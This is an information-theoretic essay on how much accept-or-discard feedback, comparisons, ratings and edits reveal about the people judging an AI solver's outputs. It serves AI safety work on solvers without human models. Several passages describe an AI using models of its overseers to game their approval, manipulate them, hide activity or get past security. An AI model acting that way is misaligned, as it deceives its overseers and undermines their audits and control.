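# How much accepting or discarding an AI's outputs reveals about people, compared with comparisons, ratings and edits

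## The solver, the feedback channel and the unit of measurement

People usually respond to what an AI system makes for them. They may keep one design and discard another, pick the better of two drafts, give a picture four stars, or return a corrected paragraph. Each response depends partly on what the person wants, so the system can learn something about their goals from it. The amount it can learn can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty that Claude Shannon developed in the late 1940s. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

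How much accepting or discarding an output reveals about people matters for a family of AI safety proposals that call for a restricted solver, an AI system that solves problems in one domain without a human model. A human model is whatever in a system lets it predict people's preferences, approval or behaviour. One such proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, while its developers use transparency tools (methods for inspecting the inside of a trained network) to check that it reasons about nothing else. Such a solver never needs to hold a conversation, but someone still has to judge its output, and if that judgement reaches the solver, it gives the solver information about a person.

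### A bracket designer and its engineer

Suppose a system designs steel brackets for fixing pumps to walls. It receives the load, the positions of the bolt holes, a price list and a program that simulates stress in metal. It proposes one bracket at a time. An engineer looks at each drawing and accepts or discards it. Accepted drawings go to the workshop.

The simulation already rejects brackets that would bend or snap, so the engineer's judgments mostly reflect what she and her firm want. These preferences include how much extra weight they will accept for a lower price, which welds the workshop hates, and how much spare strength she likes to have before she signs. The solver can work out the mechanics without her, but it could learn her preferences from her answers.

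In USC Viterbi's *The AI That Taught Itself* (2026), Krishnamachari, a researcher at the University of Southern California, imagines an AI that builds 3D models of buildings and is told after each attempt if the design is unsafe, distributes its materials badly or costs too much. This feedback includes reasons as well as verdicts, so there is much more of it than with verdicts alone. But a program could compute most of those reasons from physics and a price list, and feedback from a program need not contain anything about the people who will use the building. The bracket designer gets very little feedback, but nearly all of it comes from a person.

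The feedback channel is everything about people's reactions that gets back to the solver, and it is easy to define too narrowly. If the log also records that the engineer discarded one bracket after two seconds and another after an hour, or that she ran the same job three times before accepting anything, those facts belong to the channel too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for how well software assistants remember the way a user likes to work, shows how much effort it can take to keep information from getting through in unintended ways. It was meant to reveal a preference only through what a simulated user asks for, accepts, rejects or corrects. To prevent other leaks, it used prompt rules, a split between the simulator's private and visible output, rule-based checks and a second language model that screened the messages, followed by an audit of the messages and a manual review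 of about 300 sentences.

### Why anyone would want a solver that knows nothing about people

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case in 2019, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approval, or what looks good in the time available. They argue that human models capture the procedures. Their example is an accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, which is just what training on many accept-or-discard answers would produce.

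Kumar and Garrabrant worry most that modelling humans makes human audits less informative. If the bracket designer knows only about metal and loads, the engineer's approval is decent evidence that a bracket is good, because the solver could only aim at her approval through the mechanics. A solver that also models engineers can aim at her approval directly, and where approval and quality differ, it will put some of its effort into making the bracket look good. Kumar and Garrabrant's own example is a transit system for a new city, which the designers first test on fake city data. In their terms, human modelling raises the mutual information (defined below) between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them. They compare this to a student who revises from past test papers, whose score rises but becomes a worse measure of whether the student knows the subject.

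Another worry is that the misbehaviour caused by an ordinary bug will depend on what information the system has. A flipped sign in the objective makes a puzzle-solving system avoid solving puzzles, but it makes a system whose objective encodes human preferences pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

Then there is manipulation. Hiding an activity, getting past security and talking an overseer round are all easier with a good psychological model of the person on the other side. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system with accurate models of humans sits close, in the space of possible designs, to a system that uses those models to manipulate them. (They also raise the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person could itself suffer. That one presumably takes far more than a trickle of yes and no answers.)

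They do not claim that a solver can be perfectly ignorant. Even tasks that look independent of people, they write, reveal a little about the motives behind them. A transit system is for people to ride, and a set of abstract puzzles contains traces of whoever chose them. Before the engineer has answered anything, the bracket job already shows that someone wants a pump on a wall and that the gaps around the bolts are wide enough for a hand with a spanner.

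Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that human oversight is itself a source of this kind of knowledge. If people check how a system reasons, the system will probably learn about people in order to satisfy the checks, so a developer who insists that it know nothing about people gives up oversight that might have made it much safer. Even an audit of finished outputs is not fully independent of such knowledge, because outputs pass when they match people's preferences, and a system that reliably produces passing outputs must have some information about those preferences.

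Shah also described usefulness in terms of bits of information about what people want. Each bit halves the huge space of things an AI system might do, and the most useful systems receive many bits and interpret them correctly. Receiving too few bits limits how good the solver can get.

Garrabrant replied that safe reasoning about people shades into dangerous reasoning about people, and he doubts that anyone could reliably separate the two inside a system much cleverer than its overseers. Separating thoughts about transistors from thoughts about people seems easier to him. His reply depends on the solver having little reason to think about people, and the two men came closer to agreement on this point. Shah agreed that feedback on results can be fairly independent of humans. He said that feedback on the process behind those results brings in much more information about humans, which he had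 not appreciated at the outset.

Accepting or discarding outputs is close to the barest form of feedback on results. The engineer never sees the solver's reasoning or gives her own, but her feedback still carries some information. Kumar and Garrabrant lean towards treating human modelling as an early choice for developers between doing it very well and not doing it at all. Shah prefers to treat it as a scale. The leak through the task itself suggests that he is right, and if so, it makes sense to ask how far up the scale a given channel pushes a solver.

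### Four kinds of answer

The engineer could respond to the solver in four ways.

- An acceptance signal is one accept-or-discard answer to one output. The thumbs-up button on a chatbot's reply is an acceptance signal.
- A comparison, or duel, is a choice of the better of two outputs. The solver shows brackets A and B, and she picks B.
- A rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale, say four out of five.
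- An edit is her changed version of the output, returned to the solver: the same bracket with a thicker flange and one hole moved.

An acceptance signal and a comparison both have two possible answers, but comparisons contain only relative information, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out. An engineer who picks B over A may think that both are junk. If she accepts B, she places it above her bar for acceptance, but the solver does not see where that bar is, and it may move from one day to the next.

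Comparisons also need a rule for when a person has no preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards these ties and records each remaining judgement as 1 if the person prefers B and 0 if she prefers A. The paper treats this as a best case, because decisive judgements help most in telling which option people prefer. But a solver that learns about a person loses information if ties are discarded, since "I can't tell these apart" is informative about her. If the solver receives ties, they are part of the channel.

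### Entropy, mutual information and a limit on cleverness

Entropy measures uncertainty: it is the average number of bits needed to state an outcome that one does not yet know. Quanta Magazine (2022) describes it as the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out what a message says, and TU Berlin's *Entropy and Its Operational Meaning* adds that each question is worth at most one bit. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, lecture notes from UPC, the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, give the formula

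$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a coin can have. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Someone can learn the results of a thousand flips of the second coin with, on average, not many more than 470 yes-or-no questions. To do this, they ask about well-chosen batches of flips ("were the next five all heads?").

Mutual information is how many bits, on average, observing one thing removes from the uncertainty about another:

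$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y),$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin in the next room and shouts the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the shout there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. After it there is a nine-in-ten chance that the friend was right, which leaves 0.47 bits. So the shout carried 0.53 bits about the coin. The shout itself was heads or tails with equal probability and had a full bit of entropy, and nearly half of that was the friend's unreliability.

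The same accounting applies to the bracket designer. If $G$ is the engineer's goals, $D$ the proposed design and $A$ her answer, the quantity of interest is $I(G;A\mid D)$, the information her answer carries about her goals when the solver already knows the design. Treating the design as known matters because a solver and an engineer who both understand how steel bends share a good deal of information for that reason alone, and this overlap is harmless.

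Her answer also depends on her habits and blind spots, such as never checking the underside of a drawing, and for the manipulation worry these may matter more than her goals. A count of bits about her goals leaves them out, but the entropy of the answer limits the total. If the entropy is 0.47 bits, the answer carries at most 0.47 bits about her goals and blind spots together.

The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about its source. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$. In the coin example, suppose a second friend in the corridor passes the shout on, also with one error in ten. The final message is wrong 18% of the time (when exactly one friend errs) and carries only 0.32 bits about the coin. A smarter friend in the corridor could lose less information, but none could deliver more than the 0.53 bits that came through the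 wall.

This result is very attractive for a safety argument because it holds however intelligent the solver is. No matter how long the solver analyses the engineer's answers, it can't extract more about her than they contain. But this limits what the solver can learn about her overall only if the answers are its only source of information about her. If the log includes timing, or the job description includes her name, the solver can also learn about her in ways the limit doesn't cover.

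The solver may also know about people before it gets any feedback. If its training data included a lot of human writing, it may already have detailed models of a cautious engineer and a thrifty one, and a single bit is enough to choose between them. The inequality still holds, since the models did not come from her answer, but this is little reassurance. This is one reason to care about Kumar and Garrabrant's remark that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made.

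### How many bits, how they add up, and what they are good for

Concluding that the channel is safe because each answer is only one bit treats three separate questions as one.

The number of bits in one answer depends on which answers are possible, how predictable the engineer is, and how closely her answers track her goals. The total over many answers also depends on whether later ones repeat earlier ones. A thousand accept-or-discard answers can carry at most a thousand bits, or 125 bytes, about enough to store a sentence of plain text. They will usually carry far less, because once she has accepted fifty steel brackets, it is easy to predict that she will accept the next one.

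The number of bits the solver receives does not determine what it can do with them. Three bits that identify which kind of flaw a user overlooks seem more dangerous than four hundred bits about her preferred bolt sizes. Even when the solver learns nothing, there can be pressure towards designs that merely look good, because those are the ones she keeps.

No published work seems to have estimated how much information about people a restricted solver gets when they accept or discard its outputs. Kumar and Garrabrant use mutual information in two of their arguments but don't estimate it in either. The closest thing to an estimate is Shah's guess that feedback on process as well as results might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add perhaps 1% for a system that does sales or marketing. He said when he gave the guess that he had made up the ten.

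Related research counts human answers for other purposes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* is about telling which of two AI models people prefer, and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* is about finding the best items in a list on a small budget. Neither is about what the answers reveal about the person who gave them. *Why Bother Me Again?* is concerned with the person and includes accepting and rejecting, but it tests assistants that are supposed to learn as much about their users as they can.

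## First step: the most that one answer could carry

The entropy of an answer limits how much it can reveal about the engineer. An auditor can therefore work out the answer's ceiling, the most bits it could carry, without any theory of how she decides. This takes only a list of the possible answers and a rough idea of how often each one occurs.

To find the most that one answer could carry, the auditor lists everything the solver receives after proposing a bracket. The auditor then crosses out whatever the solver already knew, such as its own drawing, and whatever is the same every time, such as a message confirming that the file arrived. The entropy of what remains is the ceiling. If the auditor knows only that there are $N$ possible answers, they can use $\log_2 N$ as the ceiling. Entropy equals $\log_2 N$ when all $N$ answers are equally likely and is lower otherwise, according to the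 slides for *ORIE 4742*, a university course on information theory.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models with random rewards, contains a short proof for the case where someone picks one of $N$ finished candidates. Let $V$ be the standard behind the choice, $C$ the list of candidates and $K$ the position of the chosen one. Then

$$I(V;C_K\mid C)\le I(V;K\mid C)\le H(K\mid C)\le \log_2 N.$$

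Someone who already has the list of $N$ candidates learns no more about the standard from the chosen candidate than from its position in the list. That position has at most $\log_2 N$ bits of entropy, so it can reveal at most that much about the standard. In the paper, $V$ is a program that checks answers and the candidates are training runs, so picking one of eight runs reveals at most three bits. The proof also holds if an engineer replaces the program.

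| What comes back | Frequencies assumed | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or discard | 50% accepted | 1 |
| Accept or discard | 30% accepted | 0.88 |
| Accept or discard | 90% accepted | 0.47 |
| Accept or discard | 99% accepted | 0.08 |
| Comparison, no ties | equal | 1 |
| Comparison, ties allowed | equal | 1.58 |
| Pick from four | equal | 2 |
| 5-point rating | equal | 2.32 |
| 10-point rating | equal | 3.32 |
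| Edit | any drawing possible | no small fixed ceiling |

The information an edit can carry has no small fixed limit, because the engineer can return any drawing she likes. The number of bits needed to describe the edit depends on how much she changes. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) sort feedback by the size of the set people choose from, and call the set of possible freely written answers "virtually infinite".

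A rating can convey the most information when every score is equally common, and people in experiments convey less than the scale allows. Suppose the engineer gives five stars half the time, four stars 30% of the time, three stars 10% of the time, and one or two stars 5% of the time each. The entropy of her rating is then 1.79 bits instead of 2.32. People who avoid the ends of a scale also reduce the maximum it can convey. In *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, Ganzfried (2016) simulated raters who convert a score out of 100 into one of a few options, and measured how much this changed the average. When they used only four middle scores of a ten-point scale, which reduces the maximum from 3.32 bits to 2, a two-point scale gave a more accurate average in nearly a third of trials in one of his two models.

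When Ganzfried let the raters use a fifth score, the ceiling rose to 2.32 bits, but the two-point scale now won 93% of trials. The five scores were off-centre, which skewed a plain average. A method that accounted for this could correct the skew. The ceiling applies to that method too, so it can rise while a simple method's error gets worse.

Ceilings seem to rank channels sensibly. In *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a program learned to separate positive words from negative ones using answers from simulated annotators, which were built from real people's word scores. A positive-or-negative label has a ceiling of 1 bit. Picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it has eight possible answers, or 3 bits. Ranking the four and marking where the positive ones stop has 120 possible answers, or 6.9 bits. To reach 75% accuracy, the program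 needed 1,310 labels, 468 labelled picks or 191 rankings, so each pick replaced about 2.8 labels and each ranking about 6.9. These ratios match the ceilings suspiciously well, and they come from one task in which the program chose its own questions.

### Rare answers and the acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of shown outputs that people accept. At a rate of 99%, an answer can carry at most 0.08 bits on average, but a discard carries far more than an acceptance. An answer with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so each acceptance carries 0.014 bits and each discard carries 6.6. Over a thousand outputs, the 990 acceptances come to 14 bits and the ten discards come to 66.

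The *ORIE 4742* slides use a guessing game in which one player hides a submarine in a square of an 8-by-8 grid. A first shot that misses rules out one square and gives 0.02 bits of information, while a hit gives 6 bits because it locates the submarine. The average is 0.12 bits because hits are rare. Likewise, an engineer who accepts 99 brackets and discards the hundredth gives the solver one bracket worth studying, even though the average answer carries little information.

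The auditor also has to be careful about whose acceptance rate goes into the formula. Suppose half the engineers at a firm accept 99% of brackets and the other half accept 1%. Anyone who knows which group an engineer belongs to can predict her answers well, but a solver that doesn't know gets almost a full bit from her first answer, because across the firm that answer is equally likely to be an acceptance or a rejection. Using only her own acceptance rate would therefore understate the most her early answers could reveal.

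Over a long record this matters little. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the number of ways to arrange $r$ acceptances among $N$ answers as about $2^{N\,H(r/N)}$. Specifying the arrangement therefore takes about $N\,H(r/N)$ bits, which is the formula applied to her own rate. Specifying $r$ takes at most $\log_2(N+1)$ more bits, or about 10 for a thousand answers.

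### The ceiling per delivered output

The firm wants a bracket, and the solver keeps proposing them until the engineer accepts one. Let $q$ be the acceptance rate and $h$ the entropy of the whole exchange. The first answer contributes $H(q)$. With probability $1-q$ she discards the bracket, and what follows is just like a fresh start and contributes $h$ again:

$$h = H(q) + (1-q)\,h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{H(q)}{q}.$$

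At 30% this is 0.88 divided by 0.3, or 2.9 bits for each delivered bracket.

Ekroot and Cover (1991), in *The Entropy of a Randomly Stopped Sequence*, proved a more general version. If someone draws independent symbols and then stops, the entropy of the resulting sequence is the expected number of draws times the entropy per draw, plus the uncertainty about the stopping point that would remain after seeing all the symbols, including those after the stop. Here the expected number of draws is $1/q$, and the extra term is zero because the exchange stops at the first acceptance. If the engineer sometimes abandons a job for reasons of her own, the extra term is positive and the auditor has to add it.

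| Acceptance rate | Average number shown | Bits per answer | Bits per delivered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 3.33 | 0.88 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 4.69 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 8.08 |

If she accepts 99% of one solver's brackets and 1% of another's, the maximum number of bits per answer is the same for both. But the maximum per accepted bracket is 99 times as high for the second solver, because she gives 99 times as many answers for each bracket she accepts. Reporting only bits per answer therefore understates how much can be revealed per accepted bracket when the solver is bad or the user is fussy.

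The formula assumes a constant acceptance rate, but a solver that learns won't have one. The ceiling is still valid if the auditor sets $q$ to 1 divided by the average number of attempts, because a constant rate makes the number of attempts at least as hard to predict as any other pattern of acceptances with the same average.

### What a "one-bit" interface also returns

All of these figures depend on which items the solver sees. The proof in *Probe with Participation Trophies* covers only the choice of a candidate, not anything else people pass on, such as full scores. The solver usually sees other information alongside accept-or-discard decisions. The auditor can add up the ceilings of the separate items to get a ceiling for the total, because their joint entropy never exceeds the sum of their entropies.

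If the log sorts her response times into four bands, each answer could carry 2 more bits, twice what the button can carry. If the log stores milliseconds and she answers within a minute, there are 60,000 possible values and a ceiling of nearly 16 bits. Most of that is surely noise from phone calls and coffee, but a ceiling calculation can't show this, so the simplest remedy is to delete the field. Metz and colleagues class thinking time as meta-level feedback, which can indicate what the person knows. That is useful for a human model but has little to do with brackets.

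Silence also carries information. Suppose the button is optional, and she marks 5% of outputs as good, marks 5% as bad and ignores the rest. Counting only the button presses gives one bit for every ten outputs, or 0.1 bits per output. The true maximum is 0.57 bits per output, and 0.47 of those come from whether she pressed the button. Metz and colleagues note that a system can read silence as agreement, and that a voluntary thumbs-up or thumbs-down suggests a very strong reaction. They add that what people choose to comment on may help a system model their internal objectives.

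Hiding the discards does not help if the solver still learns the number of retries. "Accepted on the fourth attempt" means three discards and an acceptance, so the count gives the same information as the individual answers, up to 2.9 bits per bracket at a 30% acceptance rate. Even if the developers removed the button, a solver that gets the same job again could infer that the last bracket failed.

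If she gives a reason for a discard by choosing from a menu of eight, the reason can add at most 3 bits. Ten words of free text from a vocabulary of a thousand could add up to about 100 bits. The task she picks next is also informative, because it depends on what the firm wants done first. If she picks from a backlog of sixteen jobs, her choice can add at most 4 bits.

At a 30% acceptance rate, one delivered bracket takes 3.33 answers on average, 2.33 of them discards. The verdicts carry at most 2.9 bits, the time bands 6.7, the menu of reasons 7 and the next job 4. The total is at most about 21 bits, about seven times the figure for the verdicts alone.

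Standard advice on feedback systems makes this worse for a restricted solver. Metz and colleagues recommend that interfaces track contextual factors, and they consider timings and mouse events worth recording because they help a system model people better. Developers who want a solver without a human model would have to remove much of what such an interface collects.

### What the ceiling proves, and why it usually overstates

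If the list is complete, the ceiling holds for every solver and every kind of person. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) applies the same reasoning to training, where the capacity of the human feedback channel limits the mutual information between the feedback data and the model trained on them.

The ceiling also sets a minimum number of answers. Picking out one goal from about a million equally likely ones takes 20 bits. At 0.08 bits per answer, a solver needs at least about 250 answers. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for their word-sorting task. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that a few bits of selection can accompany a large difference in score.

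In practice, an answer usually reveals much less about her goals than the maximum, because some of the variation in her answers has nothing to do with her goals. If she discards a bracket because the workshop has run out of 8 mm plate, that discard counts towards the entropy but reveals nothing about what she wants in a bracket.

The solver can also often predict her answer from the drawing. Suppose she accepts half of all brackets, but the solver can sort them into a promising half, of which she accepts 90%, and a doubtful half, of which she accepts 10%. Her overall rate gives a ceiling of 1 bit per answer, but the ceiling falls to 0.47 bits, the entropy of her answer given the drawing.

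People also answer inconsistently. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), a study of sorting with comparisons that are sometimes wrong, gives $1-H(p)$ bits as the limit for one comparison with error rate $p$. *Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (2021) finds a limit of the same form for yes-or-no labels in a model where people are least reliable about borderline items. In that model, a label carries a full bit only if all the items are infinitely far from the boundary, half on each side. Most real brackets are nearer the boundary. If the engineer picks the bracket she likes less one time in four, her comparison carries at most 0.19 bits.

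## Second step: what an acceptance tells about goals, set against a comparison

The ceiling counts everything that makes an answer hard to predict, including the state of the workshop's steel stock. To find out how much an answer reveals about the engineer's goals, the auditor needs a response model, which is a formula for the probability of each answer given those goals. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a general method for building such models. They study robots that learn what people want, and they treat every human response, from giving a spoken instruction to pressing the off switch, as a noisy choice from a set of options.

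The recipe starts with a list $C$ of the options, meaning everything the person could have done at that moment. Each option then needs a value. Pressing an off switch has no value of its own, but the robot's path up to that point, followed by standing still, does. Jeon and colleagues call the rule that turns options into things with values the grounding, $\psi$. If $r$ stands for the person's goals, written as a value for each outcome, the probability that she chooses option $c$ is

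$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}.$$

$\beta$ is the noise parameter. At $\beta=0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best option more reliably. If one of two options is better by one unit of value, she picks it 56% of the time at $\beta=0.25$, 73% at $\beta=1$ and 95% at $\beta=3$.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best and otherwise as random as possible. This makes it a convenient default for a modeller who knows nothing else about the person, but the modeller needs data to tell how well it describes a particular engineer.

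### What she could have done instead

In a comparison the solver picks both options itself: bracket A and bracket B. The formula reduces to

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

so only the difference in value matters. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, or the logistic model. In a survey of its many derivations, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to work on chess by Ernst Zermelo in 1928.

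For an acceptance, one option is the bracket on the screen. The other is harder to pin down. Accept-or-discard is not on Jeon and colleagues' list of responses, but two close relatives are. One is reward and punishment. They cite experiments in which people reward or punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so they ground a punishment to the path that the person had expected. The other is the off switch, where the alternative is a robot that does nothing more. A discard can accordingly mean that the engineer expected a better bracket, or that she would rather have no bracket than this one. In both cases, if $s$ is the value of the alternative,

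$$P(\text{accept }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r(A)-s)}}.$$

When the user accepts a bracket, she is also comparing it with an alternative that the solver never sees. Jeon and colleagues warn that unobserved option sets are risky because a learner may guess them wrongly. If she compares each bracket with what she expects, her standard rises as the solver improves, and after twenty good brackets she may discard one that she would have accepted on the first day.

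Edits fit the recipe too, as choices among all the changes she could have made. If an interface lets her choose between discarding, rating and editing, that choice is also informative. Jeon and colleagues call it the meta-choice and point out that a learner that takes each response only at face value misses this information.

With a response model in hand, the auditor can calculate how much an answer reveals. Let $b(r)$ be the solver's belief, the probability it gives to each possible set of goals before the answer. The expected information gain is

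$$I=\sum_r b(r)\sum_{c\in C}P(c\mid r)\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}b(r')\,P(c\mid r')}.$$

The fraction compares how likely an answer is under a particular goal with how likely it is overall. If the two are the same for every answer, the logarithm is zero and the solver learns nothing. Jeon and colleagues propose the formula so that a robot can decide which kind of question to ask a person next. It is the mutual information $I(G;A\mid D)$ from the bracket example, so an auditor can use it to measure how much a question reveals about a person's goal.

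### Two goals, two brackets

Suppose the engineer wants either cheap brackets or light ones, and the solver assigns each goal a probability of 0.5. Bracket A is cheap and heavy, and bracket B is light and expensive. If she wants cheap brackets, she accepts A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3. If she wants light ones, she accepts A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.8.

The solver shows her A. Her overall chance of accepting it is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.55. The formula gives

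$$I=\tfrac12\left[0.8\log_2\tfrac{0.8}{0.55}+0.2\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.45}+0.3\log_2\tfrac{0.3}{0.55}+0.7\log_2\tfrac{0.7}{0.45}\right]=0.19\text{ bits}.$$

An acceptance raises the solver's belief in the cheap goal from 50% to 73%, and a discard lowers it to 22%. This answer can carry at most 0.99 bits, and about four fifths of that is noise with respect to her goals.

Now the solver shows her both brackets and she gives a separate answer on each. If the two answers are independent once her goal is fixed, the probabilities are:

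| Her two answers | If she wants cheap | If she wants light |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A, discards B | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Discards A, accepts B | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Accepts both | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Discards both | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When she accepts both or discards both, the solver gains no information about her goal, because each of those outcomes is equally likely under either goal. When her answers differ, which happens 62% of the time, the solver assigns 90% probability to one goal and gains 0.54 bits. The average gain is 0.62 × 0.54, or 0.34 bits. This is a little less than twice 0.19 bits, because the second answer partly repeats the first.

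She could instead pick the better of A and B. The acceptance rates alone don't determine how she would choose between them. Under the logistic model, with the same noise parameter as for acceptances, the odds that she picks A are A's acceptance odds divided by B's. If she wants cheap brackets, her acceptance odds are 4 to 1 for A and 3 to 7 for B, so she picks A with odds of 28 to 3, or 90% of the time. The comparison gives 0.54 bits of information about her goal.

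The linear model, which *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) uses to connect learning from duels with learning from scores, sets the probability of picking A to

$$\tfrac12(1+0.8-0.3)=0.75.$$

The duel then gives only 0.19 bits, about as much as a single acceptance answer. So for the same engineer with the same acceptance rates, a duel reveals nearly three times as much under one standard model as under the other.

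### Whether comparing adds noise

The two models differ in how much noise enters when she compares. In a result from this year, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, prove that two acceptance answers can imitate one duel exactly if the linear model holds. Suppose she accepts A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, independently. A program collects both answers and declares the accepted bracket the winner if she accepted only one. If she accepted both or neither, the program flips a fair coin. A then wins with probability

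$$a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\tfrac12(1+a-b).$$

The first term is the case where she accepts only A. The bracket holds the two tied cases. When the terms are added, the products $ab$ cancel, leaving the linear model. Sharma and colleagues use this to show that learning from linear duels cannot be fundamentally easier than learning from acceptances.

In the example, A wins outright 56% of the time and wins half of the 38% of cases that end in a tie, for a total of 75%. The duel carries only 0.19 bits, compared with 0.34 for the two answers behind it, because the program discards the fact that a tie occurred and gives the solver the result of a coin flip instead. By the data processing inequality, a duel of this kind can never carry more information than the two answers it came from.

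The logistic model arises from the same silent verdicts if nobody flips a coin. Hamilton and colleagues describe it as a conditional form of the Rasch model, a standard model of pass-or-fail answers. If each bracket separately passes or fails and exactly one of them passes, the chance that it was A is

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b(1-a)},$$

which is 0.56 divided by 0.62, or 90%. One way to picture this is an engineer who judges both brackets in her head and, if they tie, starts again with fresh eyes until only one passes. (Hamilton and colleagues include sudden-death play-offs among the routes to the model.) She needs 1.6 rounds on average, or 3.2 silent verdicts. That comes to 0.17 bits per verdict, exactly what she gives away per verdict when she answers on both brackets openly. On this picture the logistic duel is no better as a question. She simply does more work before she clicks.

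The logistic duel does well because the two brackets are further apart in value than either is from the engineer's bar for acceptance. At $\beta=1$, an engineer who wants cheap brackets values A at 1.39 units above her bar and B at 0.85 below it, a gap of 2.23 units. The larger gap is easier to judge if her noise stays the same, but the advantage shrinks if comparing makes her noisier. The linear model's 75% is what the logistic formula gives for this pair when $\beta$ falls to about 0.49. By the same arithmetic, a duel beats a single acceptance answer when her $\beta$ for comparing is more than about half her $\beta$ for accepting, and it beats acceptance answers on both brackets when it is more than about 0.7 of it.

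Another common model, Thurstone–Mosteller, replaces the logistic curve with the bell curve. Hamilton and colleagues say the two usually fit data almost equally well, but where the noise enters matters here too. Suppose the engineer misjudges each bracket's value by a separate random amount. An acceptance then includes one misjudgement and a duel includes two. She picks A 83% of the time, and the duel carries 0.35 bits, nearly the same as the two acceptance answers.

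Her judgement of the brackets may also be perfectly steady, so that all the noise comes from her bar. Say that A is worth 0.8 to her and B 0.3, and that her bar is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She still accepts A 80% of the time and B 30% of the time. But she always prefers A, so a duel reveals her goal completely. If she accepts or discards both brackets in one sitting, with the same bar, her answers differ half the time, and when they differ, they reveal her goal with certainty.

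| Source of the noise | How often she picks the bracket that suits her goal | One duel (bits) | Answers on both brackets (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts, coin flip for ties (linear) | 75% | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Separate misjudgement of each bracket (bell curve) | 83% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Separate verdicts, repeated until one bracket wins (logistic) | 90% | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Steady ranking, moving bar | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

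One acceptance answer carries 0.19 bits in every row. Replacing a duel button with an accept button therefore protects the engineer a great deal if she finds comparing easy, but hardly at all if comparing only adds noise. If the developers replace each duel with two accept-or-discard answers, a linear engineer reveals more than she did with the duel.

The firm can find out which row it is in by asking engineers to work to a stated goal for an afternoon and counting how often they accept each bracket alone and how often they pick A over B. With many brackets, it can also check whether the odds multiply, as the logistic model requires. If engineers prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the logistic model predicts that they will prefer A to C 84% of the time, while the linear model predicts 90%. Distinguishing between the two models takes at least a couple of hundred pairwise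 comparisons.

The check matters because a program will fit a logistic model to any comparison data, suitable or not. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the model describes the data exactly only if the odds of every choice equal a score for one output divided by a score for the other. When the odds don't have this form, fitting returns the logistic model whose predictions are closest to the data. An auditor who calculates bits from such a fit gets the figure for that model, which only approximates the real engineer.

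### What an acceptance reveals and a comparison hides

So far the solver has been unsure which bracket suits the engineer, and a duel has been at least about as informative as one acceptance answer. Suppose instead that the solver is unsure how strict she is. A lenient engineer accepts A and B with probability 0.8 each, and a strict one with probability 0.3 each. One acceptance answer again gives 0.19 bits, but a duel gives none, because strictness doesn't change which bracket she prefers.

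*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* treats this as a pitfall for people who design ranking methods. Unlike comparisons, thumbs-up ratings carry information about the average value of all the items. That information reduces uncertainty about every item but doesn't help to pick the best ones, since moving all the values up or down together leaves their order unchanged. A method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty would therefore collect too many ratings. For an auditor, the same information is a leak because it shows how much an engineer will let through. That is a fact about her approval, and Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models is largely about approval. In this respect, accepting or discarding outputs reveals more about people than comparing them does.

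A comparison also reveals nothing about what a person thinks of any particular quality that its two options share. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path over it, the robot learns that she wants it to avoid the rug, but not whether she wants it to reach the far side, because both paths end there. Whether she accepted a single path would depend partly on where it ended.

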